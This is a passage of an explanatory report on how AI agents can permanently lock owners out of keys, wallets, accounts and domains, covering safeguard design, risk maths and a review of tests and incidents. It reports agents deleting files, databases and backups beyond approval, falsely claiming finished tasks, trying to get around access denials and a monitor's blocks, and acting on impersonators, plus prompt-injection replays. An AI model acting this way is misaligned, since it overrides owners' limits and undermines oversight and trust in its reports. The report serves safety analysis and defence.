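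*CoAgent* (2026) describes a way to make such changes reversible. Each tool saves whatever it would need to undo a change before making it, and includes a script that can reverse it. However, the system deletes the saved copy when the agent's session commits its work, so the copy wouldn't help an owner who notices a missing password a week later. Restoring a whole file can also erase later edits, which happened in all eight cases where Waghmare and Sufi restored a file that someone had since edited. An owner who has added new secrets since the mistake can keep them by copying back only the missing entry.

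Agents often work in environments that are deleted after the task. CSAIL's fastest storage, for example, is erased on reboot or sooner. If an agent creates a wallet in such an environment, sends money to it and finishes the task, the only copy of the private key may be deleted with it. In an unverified forum post, *[DATA LOSS] Encrypted chats permanently bricked after PC crash*, a user of the coding tool Antigravity reported losing four conversations in a similar way. The encrypted files were still on the disk, but the user said the keys had existed only in the running program. Documents saved as plain text survived.

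Domain renewals differ from the other tasks because the agent can cause the loss by doing nothing. It might file a genuine expiry warning with the fake renewal invoices that many domain owners receive, or press "renew" and mark the task as done without noticing that the card payment failed. It could then mistake the registry's automatic one-year extension for a successful renewal. The safest rule is to leave the warning in a person's inbox until the company's account with the registrar shows the payment.

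### How small error rates add up

Let $p$ be the probability that one operation would cause a permanent lockout if nobody caught the error, and $c$ the share of these errors that people catch during the deletion window. Over $N$ operations, the chance of at least one permanent lockout is

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - p(1-c)\right)^N$$

Suppose that one operation in 10,000 contains a fatal error, and that people catch either none of these errors or 95% of them:

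| Operations | No deletion window | Window catches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 4.9% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 39% |

These rates are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. The formula also assumes that every operation is equally risky, that errors are independent, and that every deleted item has a deletion window.

A company is unlikely to catch 95% of errors without a working alert. If it relies only on a backup test every 90 days, it catches just a third of errors within a 30-day window, so its risk over 10,000 operations falls only from 63% to 49%.

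Errors by agents are unlikely to be independent. Suppose an agent makes one decision for 100 keys at a time, and one decision in 10,000 is wrong. Over 10,000 keys, the chance of any loss is about 1%, but a wrong decision would destroy 100 keys at once. The average loss is one key, the same as if the agent decided on each key separately with the same error rate, but the company may find it much harder to survive losing 100.

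### When one agent controls the key, the backup and the warnings

Companies keep backups and set up alerts so that one mistake doesn't lock them out permanently. Suppose that in a given year, losing the original key, the backup failing, and nobody noticing the warning each have a 1% chance of happening. If these events are independent, the chance of all three is one in a million.

An agent with access to a key, its backup and the warning about its deletion can cause a permanent lockout through one mistaken belief. If it wrongly concludes that the key is obsolete, it may delete the key, delete the backup as an obsolete copy, and archive the warning because it expected the deletion. If the chance of such a mistake is one in 10,000, the total risk is about 100 times higher than before.

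Büttner and Gruschka's score gives the same warning. With an original and a backup, the company has a score of 2. But if it keeps either one only as long as the agent doesn't delete it, the expression becomes

$$(\text{original} \land \text{agent}) \lor (\text{backup} \land \text{agent})$$

The agent appears twice, so it counts as ½ each time and the total falls to $½ + ½ = 1$. Adding a third copy that the agent can also delete would leave the total at 1. A threshold backup doesn't help either if the agent can delete enough shares to prevent recovery.

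The company can fix this by keeping one backup in an account the agent has no credentials for, and by sending deletion alerts to a person whose mailbox the agent can't manage. A second agent might catch some errors, but if it runs on the same model and reads the same notes, it may well make the same mistake.

### Keys and wallets made for agents

People who give an agent its own wallet have to protect the key from theft without making it easy to lose. Base, a blockchain network, warns against letting an agent generate a private key in its conversation, because logs may record the key and others could steal it. It recommends wallet services that sign transactions without showing the agent the key.

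The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase runs one such service. It keeps private keys in an isolated part of a server that even its own administrators can't enter, according to Coinbase's *Security*. The developer's program signs in with a "wallet secret", which gives access to all of a project's accounts. A developer who loses this secret can generate another on Coinbase's website after two-step verification. Access to the coins therefore depends on the developer's Coinbase account rather than on an irreplaceable secret. But the old secret stops working immediately, so the developer can't test the new one first.

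An older Coinbase design splits each private key between Coinbase and the developer, and nobody can export the complete key (Coinbase's *Wallet Types*). A thief needs both parts, but losing either one makes the wallet unusable unless that part has a backup. Coinbase also offered wallets with keys that developers could export and store themselves, which makes the keys easier to back up but also easier to steal.

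An agent can also lose track of a wallet that still works. Nunes (2026), in *Why Agent Wallets Keep Losing Money*, describes putting $5 into a Coinbase agent wallet and then signing in again with a different email. The software created a new, empty wallet and offered no way to switch back. He regained access after five hours by signing in with the original email.

Nunes, whose company sells services for agents, concludes that any agent that signs in again could lose its money. One case involving $5 is weak evidence for that. He also believes the private key existed only on his computer, while Base says Coinbase's agent wallet keeps keys in the company's own infrastructure. If Base is right, a broken computer wouldn't have permanently locked him out, but losing the email address might have.

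Another approach gives the owner and the agent separate keys. In TON's *Agentic wallet contracts*, the agent holds an "operator" key that can spend the money in one wallet. The owner's key can withdraw the money and replace or cancel the operator key, so an agent that loses its key does no lasting harm. If the owner loses their key, the agent could still send the money to a new wallet, but nobody could replace the agent's key. The agent can also spend everything in its wallet, so TON advises owners to deposit only what they can afford to risk. The contracts are an unaudited preview, and a flaw in the code can lock out owners who still have their keys, as happened with the frozen Parity wallets.

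*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes that agents sign in to services with keys that never leave a secure chip. Ganesan expects that this design would have blocked a 2025 attack in which malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' computers. The keys also can't be copied to a new computer, so when an agent moves from a laptop to the cloud, a person's signed permission allows the service to register a new key for it.

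This works because the service keeps a record of the keys it accepts, so a lost laptop only requires registering another key. The same approach would be dangerous for a key that directly controls coins or decrypts files, because no service could replace the key if the chip failed. The person who approves new keys also needs a backup for their own credential. Ganesan has not built the system yet, so it is unclear how often registration would fail.

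| Design | If the agent loses its credential | If the owner loses theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Private key in the agent's own files | Permanent lockout without a backup | The owner has no separate credential |
| Coinbase's replaceable wallet secret | The owner generates another | Coinbase would have to restore the account |
| TON's separate keys | The owner sets a new operator key | The agent may still be able to move the money |
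| Ganesan's chip-bound sign-in keys | The owner approves a new key | The service or identity provider would have to help |

### Where to put the safeguard

A company can rely on the model's judgment, ask a person to confirm, limit the agent's permissions, or have the platform delay deletion.

The model's judgment is the only safeguard that can consider the purpose of a task. A good agent might notice that a "duplicate" key belongs to an archive the company must keep for ten years, and ask before deleting the key. Judgment also applies where the platform has no protection, such as when an agent edits a local file. But an agent can't consider a dependency that nobody recorded, and the document or email it is reading may contain instructions from an attacker. Ganesan points out that attackers have already disabled safeguards that ran inside coding agents. Written rules such as CSAIL's instruction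 to stop after one failed login help, but the agent may ignore them.

Asking a person to confirm an action brings in knowledge that isn't on any computer. For example, the finance director may know that the auditors need an old archive every March. Ganesan's design sends each risky request to a person's own device with an exact description of what they would be approving, so malware on the agent's computer can't approve the request.

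People stop reading approval requests when there are too many. Waghmare and Sufi class changes to credentials and access as hard to recover from, and recommend asking a person to approve each one. They applied their approval policy to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs and counted 1,904 requests. Of the 770 runs that completed their task, 651 would have needed at least one approval. The runs used one older model on benchmark tasks, and the experiment didn't test whether people would have noticed a dangerous request. If one operation in 10,000 causes a permanent lockout and a person spends ten seconds reviewing each operation, finding one error will take about 28 hours. A company should ask for confirmation only at the last reversible step, and the request should explain what depends on the item, since few people can tell from a key's ID whether it is safe to delete.

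Confirmation steps designed for people may not slow an agent down. AWS's website makes an administrator type a key's ID before deleting it, which gives them a moment to reconsider. An agent using the command line already has to include the ID in the delete command, so typing it is not an extra step.

Limited permissions work even if the agent is wrong and nobody is watching. Google's list of permissions for rotating a key covers creating and disabling keys and re-encrypting data, but not destroying keys, so an agent can do nearly the whole job without being able to destroy a key that is still needed. In AWS, deleting an encryption key also requires a permission, and an administrator can enforce a minimum waiting period (AWS's *Schedule key deletion*). The best argument for this approach is that the company can check these settings in advance, but not every future decision by a model.

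Permissions don't prevent every loss, though. An agent that may edit a secrets file can also empty it, and restricting an agent doesn't ensure that it renews a domain. The company also has to know which tools are dangerous. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, which lets tools carry labels such as "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi compared these labels with their own ratings for 481 tools and found 118 differences. In 20 cases, an agent relying on the labels could have acted without the approval that the researchers' ratings required. These ratings are AI-assisted drafts, so the comparison doesn't prove the labels wrong.

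Delayed deletion protects against mistakes that the model, the permissions and the approver all failed to prevent. It doesn't require anyone to predict the error, and it rarely slows down ordinary work. But it can't recover a key that existed only in a deleted environment, money that the agent sent to the wrong address, or an expired domain that someone else has registered. It also fails if nobody notices the mistake before the delay ends or if the agent can shorten it.

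The most effective protection for anything a platform stores is probably a delay before deletion becomes permanent, which the agent can't shorten, with alerts to a person. If only the owner holds a secret, the owner needs a backup that the agent can't delete. Confirmation and good judgment can further reduce errors, but a company shouldn't rely on either alone to prevent permanent loss.

### Emergency accounts and tested recovery

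An emergency account is a separate administrator account that people use only when all normal access has failed. Microsoft recommends having at least two. They should use Microsoft's own domain, so that they still work if the company's domain expires. They should also use a different sign-in method from the everyday accounts. If administrators normally approve logins on their phones, for example, the emergency accounts could use physical security keys stored in fireproof safes in separate places.

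These accounts need to be exempt from some automatic security rules. Microsoft advises excluding them from policies that could block a login, giving them permanent administrator rights, and making sure their credentials don't expire or get removed by automated cleanup. Microsoft used to recommend exempting at least one account from multi-factor authentication, but now recommends a passkey or a certificate. Since the accounts are powerful and rarely used, any login should alert other administrators.

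An agent with full administrator rights could delete the emergency accounts or change their settings. It shouldn't have those rights or access to the safes, and any list of inactive accounts it works from should exclude the emergency accounts.

An emergency account only helps if it still works. Microsoft recommends testing each one at least every 90 days and after changes in IT staff. Suppose an account has a 10% chance per year of failing without anyone noticing, perhaps because someone changed a login policy. If the company tests it every 90 days and repairs any fault, the account has about a 1% chance of being broken when an emergency occurs at a random time. With a test every two years, the chance is about 10%.

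A person should run the test on a clean computer, without the agent or its saved credentials. Otherwise, the test may succeed only because of access that would be missing in an emergency. The person should also restore one of the oldest backups, since an administrator who can sign in still can't read encrypted files if the key is lost.

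## What tests and incident reports show about AI agents

In tests and in real use, AI agents have deleted an email setup, databases and at least two people's home directories. In several cases the owner or the provider could repair the damage. None of the incidents below is a verified permanent lockout, but the published tests rarely include the tasks most likely to cause one, such as destroying an old encryption key or renewing a domain.

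### An agent that deleted its own email setup

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in February 2026 in which twenty researchers tried to break six AI agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging services, stored memory and a command line. Each agent had its own virtual machine, a Proton email account and access to the chat service Discord. Each agent could run any command and rewrite its own operating instructions. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

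An agent called Ash, which belonged to a researcher named Chris, agreed to keep a fictional password secret for another researcher, Natalie. Ash then revealed that the secret existed, though not what it was, and Natalie asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, but when she kept pressing, it offered to reset the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. Natalie approved, and did so again when Ash asked a second time. Ash then deleted its email setup, lost access to its mail and announced that the secret was gone.

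Ash deleted only the email software and settings on its own machine, and Chris reinstalled them by hand. Chris found that the email itself was still in the mailbox on Proton's website. Summaries of the incident disagree about what Ash destroyed. The website for *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026) describes an agent that "destroyed its own mail server". The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email nuked its own mail client* correctly describes a local program but later refers to an email server. The February version of *Agents of Chaos* uses both descriptions, and the revised version changes most mentions of a server to "local email installation" or "mail application".

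The loss of access was temporary. The mail still existed at Proton, Chris could still sign in, and he had no deadline to meet. If the deleted files had included the only copy of an encryption key, the same command would have caused a permanent lockout, and Ash's messages before running it might have been the same.

The case also shows that an approval step protects an account's owner only if the request goes to the owner. Ash asked for confirmation before the reset, but it asked Natalie, who didn't own the account and wanted the email deleted.

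### Impersonation and missed tasks

Ash came closer to locking out its owner, Chris, in another test. A researcher changed their Discord display name to match Chris's. Ash noticed the wrong user ID in the channel they had been using, but in a new private channel it accepted the name, deleted its memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrator access. Chris could still regain access without the agent's help because he controlled the virtual machine it ran on. Someone who uses an agent hosted by another company might not have that option.

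A researcher emailed two other agents, Doug and Mira, posing as their owner Andy, and claimed that someone else had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both agents correctly refused to cooperate, but they had checked the claim by trusting that same Discord account. If the claim had been true, this check would have kept Andy out and left the thief in control.

Before an OpenClaw update on 10 February, scheduled jobs in the study often didn't run, and the agents rarely set up such jobs unless their owners told them to. An agent could miss a domain renewal in the same way, which would do more harm than a missed morning briefing. In several of the study's cases, agents also reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished. An owner who was wrongly told that a domain had been renewed would have no reason to check the registrar's website.

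Shapira and colleagues studied which failures were possible, not how often they occur. The researchers were trying to make the agents fail, and they ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent. They documented at least ten security failures, but also several attacks that the agents resisted. One agent, Ash, rejected more than 14 versions of an attempt to give it hidden instructions. A normal owner with a private agent would probably see fewer failures of this kind.

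### Which actions can an agent undo?

Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes, according to what it would take to reverse them. Applied to accounts, keys and domains, the classes look like this:

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule for the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | Looking up when a domain expires |
| R1, restorable | The agent puts back an earlier state that it saved | Act, then notify | Editing a private settings file after copying it |
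| R2, compensable | A further step, at a limited and known cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Buying a service with a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Removing an administrator |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would be enough | Never act without a person's decision | Destroying the only copy of a key |

An action belongs in R1 only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The second condition matters for credentials because an agent that is allowed to schedule the deletion of an encryption key but not to cancel it can't undo its own action, even on the first day of a 30-day waiting period. When the waiting period ends, the request moves from R3 to R4 because nobody can undo the deletion.

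Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools from 20 collections that agents can connect to. They put 333 in R0, the class for tools that change nothing, and 115 in R4, the highest class. More than half of the 203 tools that do change something are in R4. These figures don't show how often agents use the dangerous tools. Many of the 115 also have nothing to do with deletion, because R4 includes sending information to outsiders, which can't be undone.

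The tools' own labels disagreed with the researchers' ratings for 118 of 481 tools, but in 85 of those cases the label implied more caution than the rating. It implied less in the other 33, including the 20 where an agent could have skipped an approval. Fourteen of those 20 tools were in R4, and labels marked ten of them as read-only. Some of the disagreement was unavoidable because the labels have no way to express R2, so all 13 R2 tools that could be compared had to differ.

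The ratings are AI-assisted drafts, and only one person, Sufi, reviewed a sample of them. He rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. His ratings matched the drafts for 75 tools, were more severe for 67 and less severe for six. In the sample, 31 tools were rated R1 (full restoration) in the drafts, but Sufi gave that rating to only two tools. Either full restoration is much rarer than the drafts suggest or he applied a stricter standard. A second, independent reviewer would be needed to tell which.

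The classes also leave out missed renewals, an important kind of failure for domains, because they describe only tool calls that succeed as requested. An agent that never tries to renew a domain makes no call to classify, and a renewal that fails because of the payment is not a successful call.

In their recovery experiments, Waghmare and Sufi found that a saved copy could be used to undo an action that seemed irreversible. One database tool made its changes final immediately, so the usual command for cancelling them did not work. If the testers had saved the old value first, they could restore it in every trial where nobody had since changed the same entry. But whether an action can be undone may also depend on details that an agent is unlikely to know. In the tests, reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from an ordinary text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.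 These results give no general rule for whether an agent that closes a tab containing newly issued recovery codes could get them back. None of the experiments involved a real key, account or domain.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to recordings of 2,158 agent runs from two public benchmarks to see which harmful actions the rules would catch. In 949 of the runs, the test included an attacker's instructions in something the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of the 47.

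| When the rule asks for approval | Attack actions caught, out of 29 | Requests during 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before severe actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before any action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| According to the five classes, and before contacting outside addresses after reading data | 29 | 1,904 |

The last rule caught 11 more than the second with only nine more requests, but all 11 depend on treating any visit to a web page as a possible leak. An agent that has read a private document could include part of it in the address of a page it opens. When the researchers treated opening web pages as harmless, the last rule caught 18, the same number as the second.

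The advantage therefore comes from stopping leaks and is little evidence about deletions. It is still somewhat relevant to permanent loss, since a thief who obtains a private key can move the owner's coins. But if an agent were about to delete a key, the simpler rule of asking before every change would also make it ask.

All the recordings come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Newer models may fall for fewer attacks or choose different actions. A replay also can't show what the agent would have tried next if a person had refused the request.

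### Developers' own tests

AI developers test their models for destructive actions before release and publish some results in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives rates for Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests put each model in realistic workplace software for email, messaging, browsing, project management and sales. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but every task had a safe solution. It ran the tests with and without the default confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model should stop and ask the user.

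| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Any unintended outcome of the types tested | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy seems to have worked well against destructive actions, at least for Sol. With the policy, service disruptions became slightly more common for both models, though differences this small could be chance. The tasks were designed to invite mistakes, so Sol's 2.9% isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

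A rate of 0.0% is also weaker evidence than it looks. If an agent completes $n$ independent tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

with 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean tests, the true rate could be 0.3%. To rule out a fatal error in one operation out of 10,000, the rate assumed in the earlier example, OpenAI would need about 30,000 clean tests. The table gives no number of runs, and it doesn't separate deleted keys from deleted documents.

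Other tests in the same card measured how the models reacted to an obstacle, such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, and OpenAI ran the tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products. The behaviour would be much more dangerous if it involved credentials. For example, an agent that can't delete a key with its own account might look for an administrator's password in a settings file.

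Astra did better in a related test, in which a second model had just blocked one of the agent's actions as unsafe. Sol tried to get past the block in 5% of runs, usually by repeating nearly the same command, while Astra never did. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so the model can't have learned the answers during training.

OpenAI also simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra got roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, and the overall rate was very low. But it sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, or gave automated programs broader permissions than they needed. Both are a concern for an owner who relies on limited permissions to prevent a lockout. OpenAI adds that its models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, which makes good results harder to interpret.

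Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model still sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals". Its analysis of the model's internals indicates that the model recognises these actions as transgressions while taking them. If that is right, better information about what a key protects would prevent only some losses, because an agent could recognise that it should ask first and still delete the key. Anthropic writes that its monitoring of the later Mythos 5.1 found no overtly malicious actions. The models seem to do this kind of damage mainly while trying to finish a job.

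### When a missing safeguard goes unnoticed

Tests can also miss the gradual loss of safeguards in an agent that rewrites its own instructions, as the OpenClaw agents could. *Masked Erosion* (2026) examines this problem with a simulated clean-up job. The agent receives tickets to clear outdated cache or lock entries, and in the harmful versions, its notes contain a suggested shortcut that would also delete an entry still in use. Four written safeguards protect against this: limit the scope, ask the owner first, use as few permissions as possible, and do a trial run.

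Because the safeguards overlap, removing one may not change any test result. Suppose each of them independently prevents 90% of harmful deletions, and the developer checks every new version of the instructions with 100 harmful tasks:

| Safeguards left | Harmful deletions that get through | Chance that 100 tests reveal at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 63% |
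| 1 | 10% | Almost 100% |

With these illustrative figures, an agent could drop one safeguard to save time and still pass the tests nine times out of ten, even though the risk had increased tenfold. A developer can avoid this by checking that each safeguard is still in the instructions, as well as testing the agent's behaviour. The simulator in *Masked Erosion* never executes a real command, so it can measure an agent's choices but not how recoverable the damage would be.

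### Deleted home directories and databases

In July 2026, the technology investor Matt Shumer reported that an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had removed "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, his screenshot showed the agent using a command that deletes files immediately instead of moving them to the Trash. Shumer acknowledged giving the agent full access to the computer. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), which reviews nine reported incidents, attributes the deletion to a secondary agent that had misidentified the location of his home directory.

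Claude deleted a developer's 700 GB home directory during a test of safeguards against deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. Tom's Hardware attributes the deletion to a clash between two variables and reports that an automatic switch to an older model, Opus 4.8, may have contributed.

Home directories are a particular concern because many programs keep private keys, wallet files and saved logins there. An agent can accidentally destroy dozens of these credentials by deleting one wrong path. Neither report mentions a key that existed nowhere else, so both describe data loss that could have become a permanent lockout. An owner with a recent backup on a disconnected disk could recover from the same accident in an afternoon.

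Other common incidents involve databases. eWeek describes a second GPT-5.6 Sol user whose screenshot showed a message from the model that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which emptied the database's tables. In 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything.

In 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta, who had told it to wait for her approval. She believes the instruction disappeared when the agent summarised its long conversation to save space, as agents routinely do. If she is right, owners can't rely on an instruction given at the start of a long session, and should put the restriction in the agent's permissions, where a summary can't remove it.

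*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* proposes that providers promise to get the user's consent before destructive actions and keep records that would prove a violation. This could help owners get compensation, but it wouldn't restore a lost key. The proposal also works poorly for agents that use a command line, because the records would show that the agent ran a command without approval, but not which emails or files the command deleted.

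According to eWeek, OpenAI had already warned in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model could be too persistent and assume it may do anything not explicitly prohibited. Few owners would think to list every key that an agent must not delete.

### Recovered systems and stolen accounts

Some deletions that looked final turned out to be reversible. In April 2026, an agent reportedly deleted a PocketOS storage volume and its backups, and the hosting provider later recovered the data. The provider must still have had the data in some form that the agent couldn't reach. But PocketOS couldn't have counted on this, and neither could the programmer whose account AWS restored after support had told him his data was gone.

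An agent also reportedly deleted the developer Alexey Grigorev's live production system. Losses like this usually affect data more than access. The owner can still sign in to the cloud account but finds nothing there, and recovery depends on whether a backup exists.

In a self-reported case, an agent locked an owner out of a server, and the lockout was later reversed. This case is more relevant to loss of access than most of the well-known deletions, because the server still existed but the owner couldn't get into it. This kind of case is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because a single person described both the loss and the recovery.

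In 2026, strangers reportedly took over other people's accounts through Meta's support assistant, an AI system that Meta had given a role in account recovery. The owners hadn't given an agent any permissions themselves. An owner in this position may still know the old password, but the provider's records now link the account to someone else. Recovery depends on whether the provider accepts other proof of identity and on what the stranger has already deleted.

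Any assistant that can restore access for a genuine owner can also give it to an impostor. A provider could reduce the harm by delaying each change of recovery address for a few days and notifying the old address at once. Owners who had lost their old email would have to wait, but that is less harmful than a takeover the victim may not be able to undo.

Credential theft can also cause permanent loss of access. Ganesan analyses five incidents from 2025 and 2026 in which attackers stole or misused agents' credentials. The credentials were available in the agents' environment, could be copied and gave broad access. A stolen credential usually still works for its owner, unless the thief changes the password and recovery details first. If the thief transfers cryptocurrency, however, the owner can't reverse the transfer.

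### Has an agent ever locked someone out for good?

None of these incidents is a verified case of an agent destroying the only copy of a key, closing an account beyond recovery or letting a domain lapse permanently. The final outcome of some, including the two deleted home directories, isn't clear.

It would be wrong to conclude that such losses are rare. Suppose that $N$ permanent lockouts have occurred and that each has a probability $r$ of leading to a public report that others can verify. Then the chance of no verified report at all is

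$$(1 - r)^N$$

If one lockout in ten led to a verified public report, 30 lockouts would have about a 96% chance of producing at least one. If only one in a hundred did, the chance would be 26%, and even 300 lockouts would have a 5% chance of producing none. So the lack of a verified case would be good evidence against frequent lockouts only if most lockouts became public.

The share of these losses that is publicly reported, $r$, is probably low. Someone whose files vanish while an agent is running notices immediately and knows what to blame. A company whose agent destroyed an old encryption key may find out a year later, when it tries to open an old backup. By then, the agent's logs may be gone and the administrator may have left. When a domain lapses because an agent ignored a renewal notice, the log contains no harmful action, and the owner may blame the expired payment card. Companies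 also have little reason to publish a mistake that would worry their customers.

The loss of a key is also hard to verify because, as with lost bitcoin, nobody can prove that no copy survives. An owner can show that an agent deleted a file containing a key, but others have to take the owner's word that it was the only copy. A lapsed domain is easier to verify because the registry's records show the new holder, though they don't show whether a person or an agent was supposed to renew it.

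Reporting can also make agents look more dangerous than they are. Owners tend to publish complaints when they believe everything is gone, and a recovery a few days later attracts less attention. Several retellings turned Ash's deleted email setup into a destroyed mail server. People with large audiences also get unusual help. Shumer says OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, contacted him personally, so his experience is weak evidence of how support would treat an ordinary customer.

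The incidents show that agents with broad permissions delete things their owners need, sometimes including the backups. An agent that can delete a database can also delete a key. But nobody can calculate an accident rate from these incidents, because the number of agents that did similar work without an accident is unknown.

Developers could measure the risk more directly with tests that continue past the deletion window, because a test that ends when the agent reports success would miss the loss of access. A tester could give an agent a simulated company with an encryption key service, a registrar and several years of backups, then ask it to rotate the keys, remove unused accounts and handle the mail. The tester would then advance the simulated clock by a year and check whether a person could still open the oldest backup, sign in as an administrator and receive mail at the company's domain.
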